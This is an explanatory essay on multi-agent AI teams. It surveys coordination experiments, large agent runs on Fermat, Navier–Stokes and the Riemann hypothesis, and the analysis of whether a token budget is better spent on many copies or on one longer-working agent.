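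The models had very likely seen SQLite's public source code in training, so the test is weak evidence of how such a team would do on a new program. But this applies equally to both versions, so the comparison between them is still strong evidence that organisation matters. With another pair of models, both versions eventually passed the whole test, but the old version's database engine took 64,305 lines of code and the new version's took 9,908.

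The tree also lets a team use expensive copies sparingly. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and a cheaper Cursor model in every other role achieved similar quality for $1,339, of which $411 went to the workers.

### What copies have over human teams

Technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks people underestimate teams of copies because they picture one very smart assistant instead of a company full of them. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he points out that a firm can't hire a second copy of its best engineer, but could run a million copies of an AI engineer, each with the same judgement and unwritten know-how. It could also duplicate an entire team that had worked well together. Copies of one chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers and review every decision. Since the copies would share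 aims, the firm would lose less to employees pursuing their own interests. The copies could also send what they learned back to a central model, communicating through the numbers inside the network instead of words, with almost no misunderstanding. Patel gave this picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

Some kinds of copying are already routine. A new copy starts with all the model's skills, and it can also inherit a context. If an agent has spent a day learning its way around a company's software, the operator can start fifty more with the same text in their context, so they don't have to learn it again. However, Cursor's experience suggests that workers do better with a narrow context than with everything the planner knows, so copying a whole context may be most useful for planners.

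The claim about misunderstanding looks weaker. In Cursor's old run, the planners and workers were all copies of Grok 4.5, and they still got into 70,000 conflicts. They didn't know what the others had decided. Identical training doesn't supply that knowledge, so today's copies still mostly have to write it down. In Cursor's new system, the agents write a guide of limited length for each other, and every new agent reads it at the start. Patel is describing future systems that could merge what they learn directly into their weights, but he says it may still be worth communicating in tokens, because having to be brief forces a sender to work out what matters.

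Another objection, from a reader of the essay, was that a firm with a fixed budget has to divide it among its agents, so two agents get half the tokens each and must use some of them to talk to each other. A single agent may be the better buy unless speed is worth paying for. Another reader worried that one copy's mistake would appear everywhere at once. A more basic limit, according to Epoch AI, is that teams bring large gains only on tasks that split into parts needing little shared context. It believes that most economically important tasks split this way, but calls the actual share an open problem.

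### Training models to coordinate

Until recently, people wrote the rules for most AI teams. The prompt for Anthropic's research tool, for example, named the roles and specified how many workers the lead should start. In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that training would replace such rules, much as better models no longer had to be told to think step by step. A lead that has seen the task is better placed to choose the number of workers than an engineer who wrote the prompt months earlier.

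*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, explains how such training can work. Moonshot used reinforcement learning on the lead alone, while the workers were fixed versions of the model from earlier in its training. This avoids a problem of assigning credit. A right answer doesn't prove that every worker did well, and a wrong one doesn't prove that they all failed. If the workers never change, the training can concentrate on how the lead delegates. The reward for each attempt was:

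- reward = *a* × (starting workers) + *b* × (share of subtasks that workers finish) + (quality of the final result)

Moonshot added the first term because a lead in training can easily end up doing everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse. But rewarding the lead for starting workers can make it start many with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards subtasks that workers complete. Moonshot reduced *a* and *b* to zero during training, after which only the final result counted.

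Moonshot also limited each attempt by its serial depth instead of its total work. At every stage it counted the lead's steps plus those of the slowest worker. If the lead takes one step to start three workers, and they take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41. Adding fifty more short jobs doesn't change that number, but splitting the longest job into two of 20 steps reduces it to 21. None of the training prompts told the lead to use workers, but the tasks, such as searching many independent sources or working through long documents, were too long for one agent to finish within the limit.

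On searches that involve collecting many items, the team scored 79.0% and a single agent 72.8% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items. The team was also up to 4.5 times faster. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, a team can have up to 100 workers, so the speed-up is small compared with the number of copies available, even on a task that suits them. By Amdahl's law, 100 workers would produce a 4.5-fold speed-up if about 79% of the work ran in parallel. If fewer workers were active, a larger share of the work must have run in parallel.

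*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of the field, calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial case of a trained lead. It also lists the company's figures for the next version, K2.6, which can reportedly run 300 workers over 4,000 steps. The published method trains the lead to delegate but keeps the workers fixed, so they can't learn other parts of teamwork, such as negotiating with each other or editing the same file without conflicts.

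Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, had expected organising agents to take as much careful design as building a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong and that organising work is one more thing AI can learn. His main example is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, in which thousands of agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages with very little structure set by OpenAI. He also describes asking OpenAI's Codex for ideas for an article. It started three agents on its own, and thirteen after he sketched three teams in a few sentences, so a little human direction evidently still changed how the model organised the work.

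Cursor's results suggest that Mollick is right about planning, but that engineers still have to build the system underneath. The same models performed far better once people had rewritten the rules and built a version control system that could handle a thousand changes a second. Lin had wanted to include a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the comparison but dropped it after it went into runaway spirals unlike anything the other models had produced, apparently because it reacted more strongly to literal and emphasised wording. If instructions that work for one model can derail the next, developers have another reason to train coordination into the model instead of writing it into the prompt.

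## What have teams of hundreds or thousands of copies achieved?

The best-documented large teams of copies have worked on mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI put teams ranging from a few dozen to about ten thousand agents on some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Both companies published enough detail to show roughly how the agents shared the work and how much people helped them.

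### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and the agents' task was to formalise it, which means rewriting it in the proof-checking language Lean. A proof for human readers skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published results, but a Lean proof can rely only on results that someone has already formalised. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort to formalise the theorem in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

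Anthropic finished the job in 11 days in August 2026 and published the result in September. Dozens of agents running an unreleased Claude model wrote about 6 billion tokens. The finished proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics.

The first attempts had failed. The agents proved some results, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

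The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of everything still to be proved. If an agent can't prove statement A directly but sees that it would follow from two simpler statements, B and C, it adds B and C to the graph and links them to A. Two other agents can then prove B and C at the same time, without knowing why A matters. An agent that has just started, or has lost track of its work, can use the graph to find statements that are ready to work on. Prove2Me also keeps each statement and its proof in separate files, so the agents avoid the editing conflicts that overwhelmed Cursor's team. Each statement has a plain-language description, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

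Agents working from a graph like this can waste a lot of work if one of its statements is false. According to Anthropic's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's argument, and the second agent abandoned its planned route. On the fourth day, an agent reviewed a lemma that another had expected to take a few days and found that the proof needed a theorem that had been estimated to take months. Copies of one model can evidently catch some of each other's mistakes, at least when they check a precise claim.

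The only mathematics people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. But the agents relied on a good deal of human planning. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument, which already divides the proof into major theorems, and adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects. People had also designed the platform that rescued the effort. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

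In November, Anthropic repeated the task with 1,000 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The agents shared files through a standard version control system and used a SQL database, a set of tables that any of them could read and change, to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The database had no built-in way to represent theorems or dependencies, so the agents had to decide what to record. During the run, the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left and encouraged it to keep going.

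Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs on a single shared machine because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. For the large run, it gave each agent its own lightweight virtual machine.

The team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. It used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. A factor of three in the speed-up came from using fewer tokens, and another factor of three came from producing them faster, at about 70 million an hour compared with 23 million. But the team had at least ten times as many agents, so the average agent wrote much less per hour than in the first run. Some agents were probably waiting for Lean to check their work or for the lead to assign them more.

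The two runs can't show what the extra agents contributed, because too much else changed. The second team had a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The milestones alone determined much of how the problem was divided. Any of these advantages could explain why the second team needed fewer tokens. The November run does show that a thousand agents can finish a very long job with general-purpose tools and hardly any human direction, once someone has set the milestones.

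### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. No proof existed, so a team had to find one before it could be formalised.

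*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is OpenAI's account of how its agents did this. On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It set a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups and let them exchange messages only within their own group. It asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so copies worked on both answers even if the model was inclined to favour one.

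The breakthrough came from an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on them for about 50 hours and proved that they can develop a singularity without any outside force. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and added the Euler proof to the agents' prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

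OpenAI also used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), compared this to a bumblebee carrying information between groups. The group that found the solution had received ideas this way and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It showed that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity, and it reached this answer 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check the proof in Lean.

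The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents had run throughout, each would have sent about 270 messages. Even at 100 tokens a message, the messages would total 270 million tokens, far more than fits in any current model's context. OpenAI's staff and Codex helped select what each agent read.

Mollick's description of a team with very little imposed structure fits how the agents worked within each group better than it fits the whole effort, because OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, assigned the opposing versions, noticed that the Euler result mattered and redirected the agents. A larger team of agents might have done all this itself.

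OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) calculates that 130 billion tokens would cost about $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, though the internal model's running cost could be quite different. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens across all the problems it tried. The other 170 billion went to Euler, to smaller problems and to Millennium problems for which OpenAI announced no solution at the time. OpenAI moved agents away from those problems before they had finished, so this isn't a fair measure of failure.

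#### The dispute over credit and data

Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems with the help of AI. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released their own proof that the Euler equations can develop a singularity, in their case with an outside force. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by a completely different method. The full Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to the pair's. The basic idea behind their programme came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been developing it for several years.

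The dispute also concerns private data, because the pair had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the rumours to the internet, but the blog post *A Modest Proposal* reports finding none there from 1 September.

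If some of the pair's ideas reached the model through its training data, the agents discovered less for themselves in those 88 hours than it seems. Even an accurate rumour with no mathematical content would have helped, by suggesting that a problem most people considered out of reach was already worth millions of dollars of computation.

#### Where the result stands

The Lean proof settles the version of the problem that allows an outside force, which is enough to resolve the official prize question. OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the prize. The written proof is less secure, because checking the Lean proof doesn't check the written one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two proofs don't correspond.

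Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November. The difference is that their singularity needs no outside force, judging by the title of a post by the mathematician Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Torres says Tao classed the write-up as readable but incomplete.

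### Riemann and the 2,600 problems

The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of it that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked the proof.

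The number of copies behind it isn't public. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) states that Alpöge worked with internal Claude models, but he hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026).

The length of the proof allows a very rough guess at how many copies worked on it. At the first Fermat team's rate of 6 billion tokens for 13 million lines, the proof's 17 million lines would take about 8 billion tokens. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions Alpöge's own timeline, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. Writing 8 billion tokens in those 41 days would take about 45 copies running nonstop at 50 tokens a second. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower, because nobody outside Anthropic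 knows how many tokens went into failed ideas.

Whatever the number, an expert steered this work much more closely than anyone steered the Fermat teams. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he chose which two ideas to combine and guided Claude to the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof is strong evidence of what current models can do with a very good mathematician, but hardly any evidence about large teams.

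A modest team achieved a smaller result in August. An unreleased Claude model raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reported that this took two sessions and 31 million tokens, about one four-thousandth of what OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model tried 650 ideas without success before it coordinated about 60 subagents.

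The largest number of solved problems came from a volunteer effort over the Thanksgiving weekend. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems* describes volunteers who used their AI subscriptions to work on open problems. The total is a count of problems, not copies, and it is little evidence of what many copies can do on one problem. Separate problems need no coordination, so a group with twice as many subscriptions can try twice as many problems. Judging the success rate would also require knowing how many problems the agents tried and how hard they were.

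### Software and biology

The clearest success outside mathematics used a much smaller team of 16 agents. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had them write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked on a shared body of code without active human intervention. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. This is a demanding test because Linux is a huge program and one mistranslated instruction can stop it from working.

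Software can pass a demanding test and still not be a finished product. Before the SQLite experiment, Cursor had a large team build a web browser from scratch, which Lin describes as a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. Building a browser involves thousands of small decisions about what users will find fast, clear and convenient, and automatic tests catch only some of the bad ones.

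Scientific research can be even harder to check. In October 2026 OpenAI had thousands of agents analyse data on millions of mouse brain cells in a study of a disease resembling Parkinson's. They finished in 32 minutes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. This kind of work is easy to split because different agents can examine different cells or test different hypotheses. But the agents produced possible clues, which no program can confirm the way Lean confirms a proof. Someone has to test them in experiments, which take far longer than the analysis did. More agents would produce more clues to test, and this could slow the research down if there is no good way to rank them.

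### The missing comparison with one agent

The Fermat and compiler teams could check their work piece by piece, which helps a large team in a way that checking only the final answer doesn't. A lead normally has to trust its workers' reports or spend tokens rereading their work. In the Fermat runs, when a helper reported that it had proved a lemma, Lean could confirm this without the lead reading the proof. An agent could then build on any of 29,511 theorems without knowing how another agent had proved it. Legal arguments and business plans also have parts, but the later parts often depend on earlier judgements that no program can certify.

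The agents searching for the Navier–Stokes proof spent most of the 88 hours looking for an idea. Lean checked the finished argument, but the agents and OpenAI's staff had to judge which ideas were promising. Of all these runs, this one is the best evidence that a very large team can help with discovery as well as construction, but it doesn't show that the team had to be so large. The Euler breakthrough took a hundredth as many agents, and the model improved during the work.

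None of the companies has published a run of one agent with the same model, the same starting material and the same token budget. One reason is practical. At 50 tokens a second, even without waiting for Lean or other tools, a single copy would need this long to write as much as each team did:

| Run | Agents | Output tokens | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on zeta zeros | about 60 | 31 million | 7 days |
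| Fermat, November | 1,000 | about 2 billion | 15 months |
| Fermat, August | dozens | about 6 billion | 3.8 years |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 130 billion | 82 years |

The teams therefore made it possible to use a huge amount of computation in days, which is valuable even if they used it inefficiently. A single agent might have needed fewer tokens, because it would have written no messages and duplicated no work, or more, because it would have had to keep track of a project far too large for its context.

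Smaller teams would make a more practical comparison. With the November run's budget of 2 billion tokens, ten agents could write for about 46 days, and a hundred for under five days. At GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens, each run would cost about $100,000, not counting the tokens the agents read. A company could give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 the same model and the same 60 statements, and count how many each team proved before the tokens ran out.

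## Is a fixed budget better spent on more copies or on longer thought by one?

A developer with a budget of ten million tokens can give them all to one copy that works for a long time, or divide them among ten copies that work at once. The large team runs don't show which is better, because nobody published a run of one agent with the same budget. Smaller experiments suggest that one copy gets more out of each token as long as it can use extra tokens well, while a team gets its answer sooner. How long a copy can keep using tokens well varies greatly between models and tasks.

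### Twice the tokens in half the time

Toby Ord's essay *Swarm Scaling* (2026) treats teams of agents as one more way to spend inference compute. Its main result, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, is that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because all four worked in parallel, the team could in theory finish in half the time. At 50 tokens a second, a single agent that needed a million tokens would take about five and a half hours, while the team would write two million in under three hours.

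This comparison is enough to estimate the parallel exponent, λ, which measures how much a group loses by working in parallel. If *N* agents write *x* tokens each, suppose that they do as well as one agent writing *N*^λ × *x* tokens. An exponent of 1 means that four agents match one agent with four times the tokens, and an exponent of 0 means that the other three add nothing. In Ord's comparison, four agents with half the tokens each matched one agent:

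- 4^λ × ½ = 1
- 4^λ = 2
- λ = 0.5

Ord's wider range is a 3- to 5-fold gain from ten times as many agents, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. A threefold gain means that the team does as well as one agent with three times the tokens, not that it solves three times as many problems. Tripling one agent's tokens usually raises its score by much less than a factor of three. Economists who study research call the shortfall from a tenfold gain "stepping on toes", and Clark points out that AI teams seem to suffer from it much as human teams do.

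If *N* agents have to share a fixed budget *B*, each gets *B*/*N*, and together they do as well as one agent with *B* × *N*^(λ − 1) tokens. With λ at 0.5, four agents sharing a budget are worth one agent with half of it, and a hundred are worth one agent with a tenth of it. Dividing the budget loses whenever λ is below 1, and dividing it further loses more. In exchange, the team saves time:

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Extra tokens if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Extra tokens if λ = 0.7 |
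|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2× | 2× | 2.6× | 1.5× |
| 10 | 3.2× | 3.2× | 5× | 2× |
| 100 | 10× | 10× | 25× | 4× |
| 1,000 | 32× | 32× | 126× | 8× |

The "extra tokens" columns give the team's total tokens as a multiple of what one agent would need for the same result. On these figures, a thousand agents could do one agent's year of work in 3 to 12 days, using 8 to 32 times as many tokens.

The last row is risky because very different curves can fit the same result for four agents. Amdahl's law also gives four agents a twofold speed-up if two thirds of the work can run in parallel. It predicts 2.5-fold for ten agents, not far below the bottom of Ord's range, but never more than threefold for any number of agents. The result for four agents is therefore compatible with a thousand agents being worth 32 agents' tokens or only 3.

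Larger teams also run into new kinds of problems. Four agents form 6 pairs whose members could interfere with each other, while a thousand form 499,500. For example, the editing conflicts that overwhelmed one of Cursor's large coding teams would be rare among four agents. But λ could be close to 1 for a job that splits into thousands of separate lemmas, each of which Lean can check. λ depends on the task and on how well the team is organised, so a value from one set of tasks may be badly wrong for another.

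### Comparisons with unequal budgets

Ord's comparison counts the tokens of every agent in the team. Many reported successes come from comparing a team with a single agent that used far fewer tokens. In Anthropic's test of its research tool, for example, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent but used 3.75 times the tokens, and Epoch AI attributes many such improvements to the extra tokens.

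A hypothetical example shows how the 90.2% figure can mislead. Suppose the single agent answered 40% of the questions correctly, so the team answered 76%. If all the questions were equally hard, three independent attempts by the single agent would include a right answer 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³) and cost less than the team did. Real questions vary in difficulty, and someone would have to pick out the right answers, so simple repetition would probably recover only part of the team's gain. We can't tell how much from the 90.2% figure.

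A more informative test is to replace a team with one agent and see what gets worse. According to *The Illusion of the Swarm*, a critical essay on multi-agent systems, Li's team at the University of British Columbia did this in 2026 and found that many of the systems could become a single agent with a set of skills, meaning instructions for the different parts of the job. The single agent used 53.7% fewer tokens and did work of comparable quality. The teams therefore used about 2.2 times as many tokens for similar results, which is close to Ord's factor of two.

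The single agent also took 49.5% less time, probably because the agents in those teams mostly took turns, with a planner handing over to a writer and the writer to a reviewer. A team that works this way has all the overhead of passing messages but saves no time by working in parallel.

### When one copy can't use the extra tokens

A single copy makes better use of a fixed budget only if it can improve its answer by working longer, and some models can't. Using Llama 3.1 70B, Wunderlich and colleagues compared voting with three other methods, giving each method up to about 20 times the compute of one ordinary answer. In self-refinement, one copy repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. In debate, several copies read each other's answers and revise their own before they vote. In a mixture of agents, several copies answer the question, then each reads all the answers and writes a new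 one. After a few such layers, one copy writes the final answer.

| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 64.3% |
| Self-refinement | below 64.3% |
| Voting among 10 copies | 68.7% |
| Debate, 4 copies | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents, 5 copies and 4 layers | 71.4% |

For this model, extra copies were clearly a better use of the budget than having one copy revise its work, since revision made the answers worse. The differences between the three group methods are less certain. The mixture beat voting by 2.7 points, but with 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Still, the mixture also tended to score higher on a second benchmark and with a smaller Llama model.

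Three copies and two layers were enough for most of the gain, reaching 70.1%. In debate, going beyond four copies lowered accuracy. On average across all the methods, the extra compute helped most on questions that the model had rarely got right, raising accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4%. Accuracy on easy questions rose only from 94.4% to 96.6%.

Llama 3.1 is not a reasoning model, though. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer, and nearly all of today's leading models are of this type. Self-refinement by an older model is a poor substitute for an hour of thought by a current one, so this experiment probably overstates how well copies compare with longer thought.

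*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task where longer work does help. The models had to write short programs and prove them correct in Lean. A sequential agent submits an attempt, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. In the team version, one agent writes the program, and software splits the proof into subgoals that other agents try to prove at the same time. An agent that believes its subgoal can't be proved may ask for a change to the program, and the team keeps any finished proofs that still apply.

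On a set of tasks called Clever, the sequential agent had 16 separate attempts at each problem, with up to 32 turns in each. The team had up to 128 agents with eight turns each, so its limit of 1,024 turns was twice as high. The sequential agent nevertheless did better with three of the four models:

| Model | Sequential agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6% | 41.0% |
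| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.8% | 34.2% |

The pattern was the same on a second set of tasks, where the team again came out ahead only with Gemini.

However, the sequential agent's results didn't come from one copy working for as long as possible. Gloeckle and colleagues found that when GPT-5 worked sequentially on Clever, two shorter attempts solved more problems than one long one at any budget above 22 calls to the model. When they compared many ways of dividing a budget, attempts of 6 to 16 turns worked best.

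The arithmetic explains why the point can come so early. Suppose a copy with half the budget has a chance *p* of solving a problem. Two such copies then have a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)², and one copy with the whole budget has to beat that. If *p* is 40%, doubling the length of the attempt has to raise the chance of success above 64%. An agent that is still making progress might manage this, but one that has committed to a bad approach probably won't. A fresh copy starts without that mistake, and Lean then identifies any attempt that succeeded.

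The team used its calls less efficiently overall, but a fresh start became the better choice only after about 1,200 calls, more than fifty times later. The agents in a team share finished proofs, so further work can build on earlier work.

### A condition for dividing the budget

In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) worked out, for a simplified case, when dividing a budget among copies should beat spending it all on one. The copies answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each copy can read only a limited number of messages, so a large team votes in small groups, then combines the groups' answers in further rounds of voting, arranged as a tree.

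They measure success by the lead over chance, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. A copy that is right 55% of the time has a lead of 0.10. While the lead is small, two exponents describe how it grows:

- one copy with *x* tokens: lead is proportional to *x*^β
- *N* copies voting in a tree: lead is proportional to *N*^*s*

Dividing the budget among copies works better if *s* is greater than β and the budget is large enough to cover the messages between them. If β is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3, one copy needs 32 times as many tokens to double its lead. Ten times as many copies would also double it, so adding copies uses fewer tokens.

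The exponent *s* depends on how much each round of voting multiplies a small lead. Liu and colleagues call this multiplier α:

- α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × *g*)
- *s* = log α ÷ log *b*

Here *b* is the size of each voting group, and *g* is the multiplier a group would have if its members made independent errors, which is 1.875 for groups of five. The error correlation, ρ, measures how much two copies tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The last term, γ, is the share of the lead that survives when one copy passes its answer to the next. It is 1 if messages are perfectly reliable.

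With groups of five, perfect messages and a correlation of 0.29, each round multiplies the lead by 1.62, which gives the *s* of 0.3 used above. If γ falls to 0.6, the multiplier drops to 0.97, so each round slightly reduces the lead, and a deep enough tree does no better than tossing a coin. This sudden change from growth to collapse is the "phase transition" in the title. Adding layers therefore makes a team with poor communication worse.

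Even when dividing the budget is better, the gain can be small. Suppose, with the same exponents, that messages use 2,500 tokens per copy. Under the formulas, each copy should then get 5,000 tokens to think with, and dividing the budget starts to beat giving it all to one copy at a total of about 17,000 tokens. With 750,000 tokens, the team would have about 100 copies, and its lead would be 1.46 times that of one copy with the whole budget. If that one copy were right 55% of the time, the team would be right about 57% of the time.

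The model also caps *s* at ½ for votes of this kind, because doubling a small lead takes four times as many voters, even when they are perfectly independent. If one copy's lead grows faster than the square root of its tokens, no voting tree can beat that copy on a large budget. Teams that exchange proofs or detailed reports instead of votes aren't subject to this limit.

These exponents also help to reconcile Ord's result with the Llama experiment. If messages use none of the budget, *N* copies match one copy that has *N*^(*s*/β) times the tokens, so λ = *s*/β. Splitting a fixed budget among copies works better than giving it all to one only when λ is above 1. Ord's agents, with a λ of 0.5 to 0.7, evidently gained substantially from longer work. Llama gained nothing from revising its own answers, so its β was effectively zero and almost any benefit from extra copies was enough to make splitting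 the budget better.

Liu and colleagues checked the mathematics with simulated votes, not real AI agents. For evidence from real agents, they cite Kim and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a large Google study that compared different kinds of teams on matched budgets. Teams did better than a single agent mainly on tasks that split into independent parts. On tasks that involve heavy tool use, combining the agents' records could make results worse, because coordination used up context that the agents needed for the task. Merging answers carelessly could also spread one agent's mistake through the team, though a more structured team could limit the damage.

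Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less, and sometimes lowered performance, on tasks where a single agent already did well. If that holds generally, teams will become less useful on the tasks they help with today as models improve, and developers will have to use them on harder tasks to see a benefit.

### Running out of context

Ord acknowledges that very long jobs may be an exception to his conclusion. Measurements of how much a model gains from longer thought usually stop well short of the model's context limit, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that goes past its limit has to replace some of its earlier work with a summary, which is called compaction, and it loses detail each time. Ord guesses that a single agent's returns would fall somewhat after this point. After many millions of tokens and many rounds of compaction, a team might be able to compete.

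Teams have this problem too. If ten agents each do 900,000 tokens of work, none of them can read all nine million, so they have to send each other summaries. Relying on another agent's summary may not be very different from relying on your own. But the results for teams already reflect the harm done by working from summaries, while the results for single agents don't yet reflect much compaction. The measured λ may therefore understate how well teams would do, relative to single agents, on very long jobs.

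A long context also takes a lot of compute well before it reaches the model's limit, because an agent's software normally sends the whole record of its work back to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 10,000 tokens, an agent that works for 100 turns processes 10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 50 million tokens. Ten agents that take ten turns each process 5.5 million in total. Storing the results of earlier reading greatly reduces this computation but doesn't eliminate it.

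Reading can use up most of the budget when a job covers a large amount of material. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes a security audit of a program with 512 source files and about 2.4 million tokens of code. Doubleword projected that a single agent would process about 300 million tokens, or 125 times the length of the code, while its team of agents processed 5.6 million. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because Doubleword built the team software and only estimated the single agent's figure. But the audit does suit a team, because different agents can read different files and the code wouldn't all fit in one agent's million-token context.

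A developer therefore has to decide what counts toward the fixed budget. One agent may use less of it than many copies would if only tokens written count, but more if every token read counts too.

### Faster answers and harder problems

Ord sees speed as the main reason to use a team. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, similarly argues that adding agents helps more with speed than with harder problems. The two benefits are easy to confuse, but a team can solve harder problems only if it finds answers that one agent would never reach, however long it worked, rather than reaching the same answers sooner.

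According to Doubleword, a team of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 agents worked up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and scored higher on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web (78.4% compared with 60.6%). The team may be able to find facts that a single agent can't, or it may just have searched more. To find out, someone would have to let the single agent search until its score stopped rising. The team would have a real advantage on harder questions if that score levelled off near 60%, but would only have saved time if it reached 78%.

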